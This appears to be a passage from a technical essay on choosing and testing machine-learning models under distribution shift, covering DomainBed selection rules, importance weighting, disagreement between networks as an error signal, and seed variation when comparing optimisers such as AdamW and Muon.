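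*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and compared three ways of choosing a model. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and measures accuracy on it. The third uses data from the test domain, with only 20 evaluations and no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third a valid way to benchmark. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

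Ordinary training averaged 67.0% with the first rule, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the third. Much of this difference comes from ColoredMNIST, where the colours reverse in the test data. Without it, the averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. The rule can also change a ranking. Invariant risk minimisation is a method meant to ignore patterns that change between domains. On ColoredMNIST, it and ordinary training both scored about 52% with the first rule, but with the third it scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%.

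Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, and that it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) states that choosing settings on familiar data works only if the shift to new data roughly preserves the order of the models. The new data can be much harder, as long as the same model remains best. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the best setting on familiar scans was not the best on at least one shifted test set, though the loss in accuracy was small.

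Naganuma and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion about optimisers whether they compared networks with high accuracy on familiar data or picked the best ones using test results. Reporting both results, clearly labelled, shows whether a conclusion depends on how the networks were chosen.

More elaborate selection rules don't necessarily help. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a rule on two image collections while looking at the test results. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 settings that do best on familiar data, then picks the one with the best combination of high and steady accuracy on left-out training domains. Zaveri then fixed the rule and tried it on two new collections, where its average advantage over using familiar data alone was 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0). It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine, with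 differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. Anyone who designs a selection rule after seeing test results needs fresh data to find out whether it works.

Another option is to choose settings on data that matches neither the training set nor the test set, which *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) calls "OoD validation". The engineer could choose settings on sums of 11 and 12 digits and keep those of 15 to 20 digits for one final test. The engineer then has to report that slightly longer sums helped to choose the model.

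If unlabelled test inputs are available, the engineer can instead reweight the familiar examples to resemble them. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that imitate physical simulations, uses methods based on the identity

$$\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] = \mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[\beta(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)\big], \qquad \beta(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} .$$

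Suppose 10% of the familiar photographs show night scenes, but 50% of the new ones do. Each familiar night photograph then gets a weight of 5 and each familiar day photograph a weight of 0.56. Suppose also that one model has errors of 2% by day and 20% by night, while a second has errors of 4% and 10%. Before weighting, the first model has the lower overall error, at 3.8% compared with 4.6%. After weighting, their errors are 11% and 7%, so the second model is better.

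The method assumes that each input has the same label distribution in both datasets and that there are training examples wherever there are test inputs. Outside the training range, $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero and the weight is undefined, so no weighting of 10-digit sums can estimate the error on 15-digit ones. The method can help when the test set contains the same kinds of input in different proportions, but not with extrapolation in the strict sense.

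### What disagreement between models reveals

When two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so a tester can detect errors without knowing the right answer. If they disagree on half the inputs, their average error must be at least 25%. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks from D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The networks' average error was 24% on ImageNet and 74% on ObjectNet, so the disagreement correctly indicated that ObjectNet was harder but understated the error on both.

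In linear regression, exact fits reached by different optimisers can disagree only on inputs whose answer the training data don't determine. These inputs are good candidates for human labelling, or for referral to a person in a system that hands over difficult cases. For neural networks, the tester also needs to know how often two runs of the same optimiser disagree when only the seed differs. Only disagreement between optimisers above that rate is evidence that the choice of optimiser matters. Cortesi and colleagues compared their share-price forecasts in this way.

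Agreement between networks is much weaker evidence than disagreement. A unit that is dormant from the start keeps its random starting weights under SGD, Adam and Muon alike, unless weight decay changes them. Networks with the same starting weights can then agree about inputs that activate the unit, even though the training data never influenced the unit's contribution to the output. The networks should therefore have the same starting weights when comparing optimisers, but different ones when looking for inputs whose outputs the data don't determine.

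Varying the starting weights doesn't prevent errors that come from the shared architecture or training data. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' networks were wrong on 526 of 9,815 familiar examples. Each example had only two possible wrong answers, so on each of the 526, at least 50 networks must have given the same one. Some of these examples probably had wrong labels, but others needed counting or everyday knowledge that the networks lacked.

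### Models that are too large to retrain

Few testers can afford to train a large language model even once. They can still test whether a finished model handles a particular kind of new input, but the result doesn't show how the optimiser contributed. Comparing a released model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect either, because their training text usually differs too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changing the text affected the pattern of losses far more than changing the optimiser did.

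A tester who can't inspect the training text can't be sure that a test is new to the model. Made-up material reduces this problem. For example, the tester can invent words and a rule for combining them, show the model some combinations in the prompt, and ask for the others.

Retraining a small part of a model is often practical. Ginjala and colleagues took a speech model built on a 2-billion-weight language model, froze most of it, and trained about 53 million weights, using one graphics processor per run. Every run started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and the random switching-off of units during training. These differences alone produced the 8.57-point range on Common Voice. A version built on an 8-billion-weight language model had a range of 2.66 points across three seeds, compared with 0.06 on familiar recordings.

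The same design could compare two optimisers, but only as methods of fine-tuning. The optimiser used in pretraining might have an advantage, since Liu, Wang and Zhang found that models forget least when fine-tuned with the same one.

Testers can also use smaller models that others have already trained with several seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine new seeds for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 to 410 million weights, with about 7,000 checkpoints in total. Running a proposed test on these models shows how much its scores vary between seeds, which helps a tester judge whether a gap between two larger models is surprising.

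However, variation between small models may overstate the variation between large ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much predicted word probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then less alike. The larger ones then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words and content words such as nouns than for common and grammatical words, so a test that depends on rare words is likely to need more seeds.

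The ranking of optimisers can also change with model size. In the fine-tuning experiments of Li and colleagues, AdamW overtook Muon at far less pretraining data per weight in the largest models than in the smallest. A tester who uses small models to predict how a large one will behave should train small models of several sizes on several amounts of data, and check whether the gap between the optimisers grows, shrinks or reverses.
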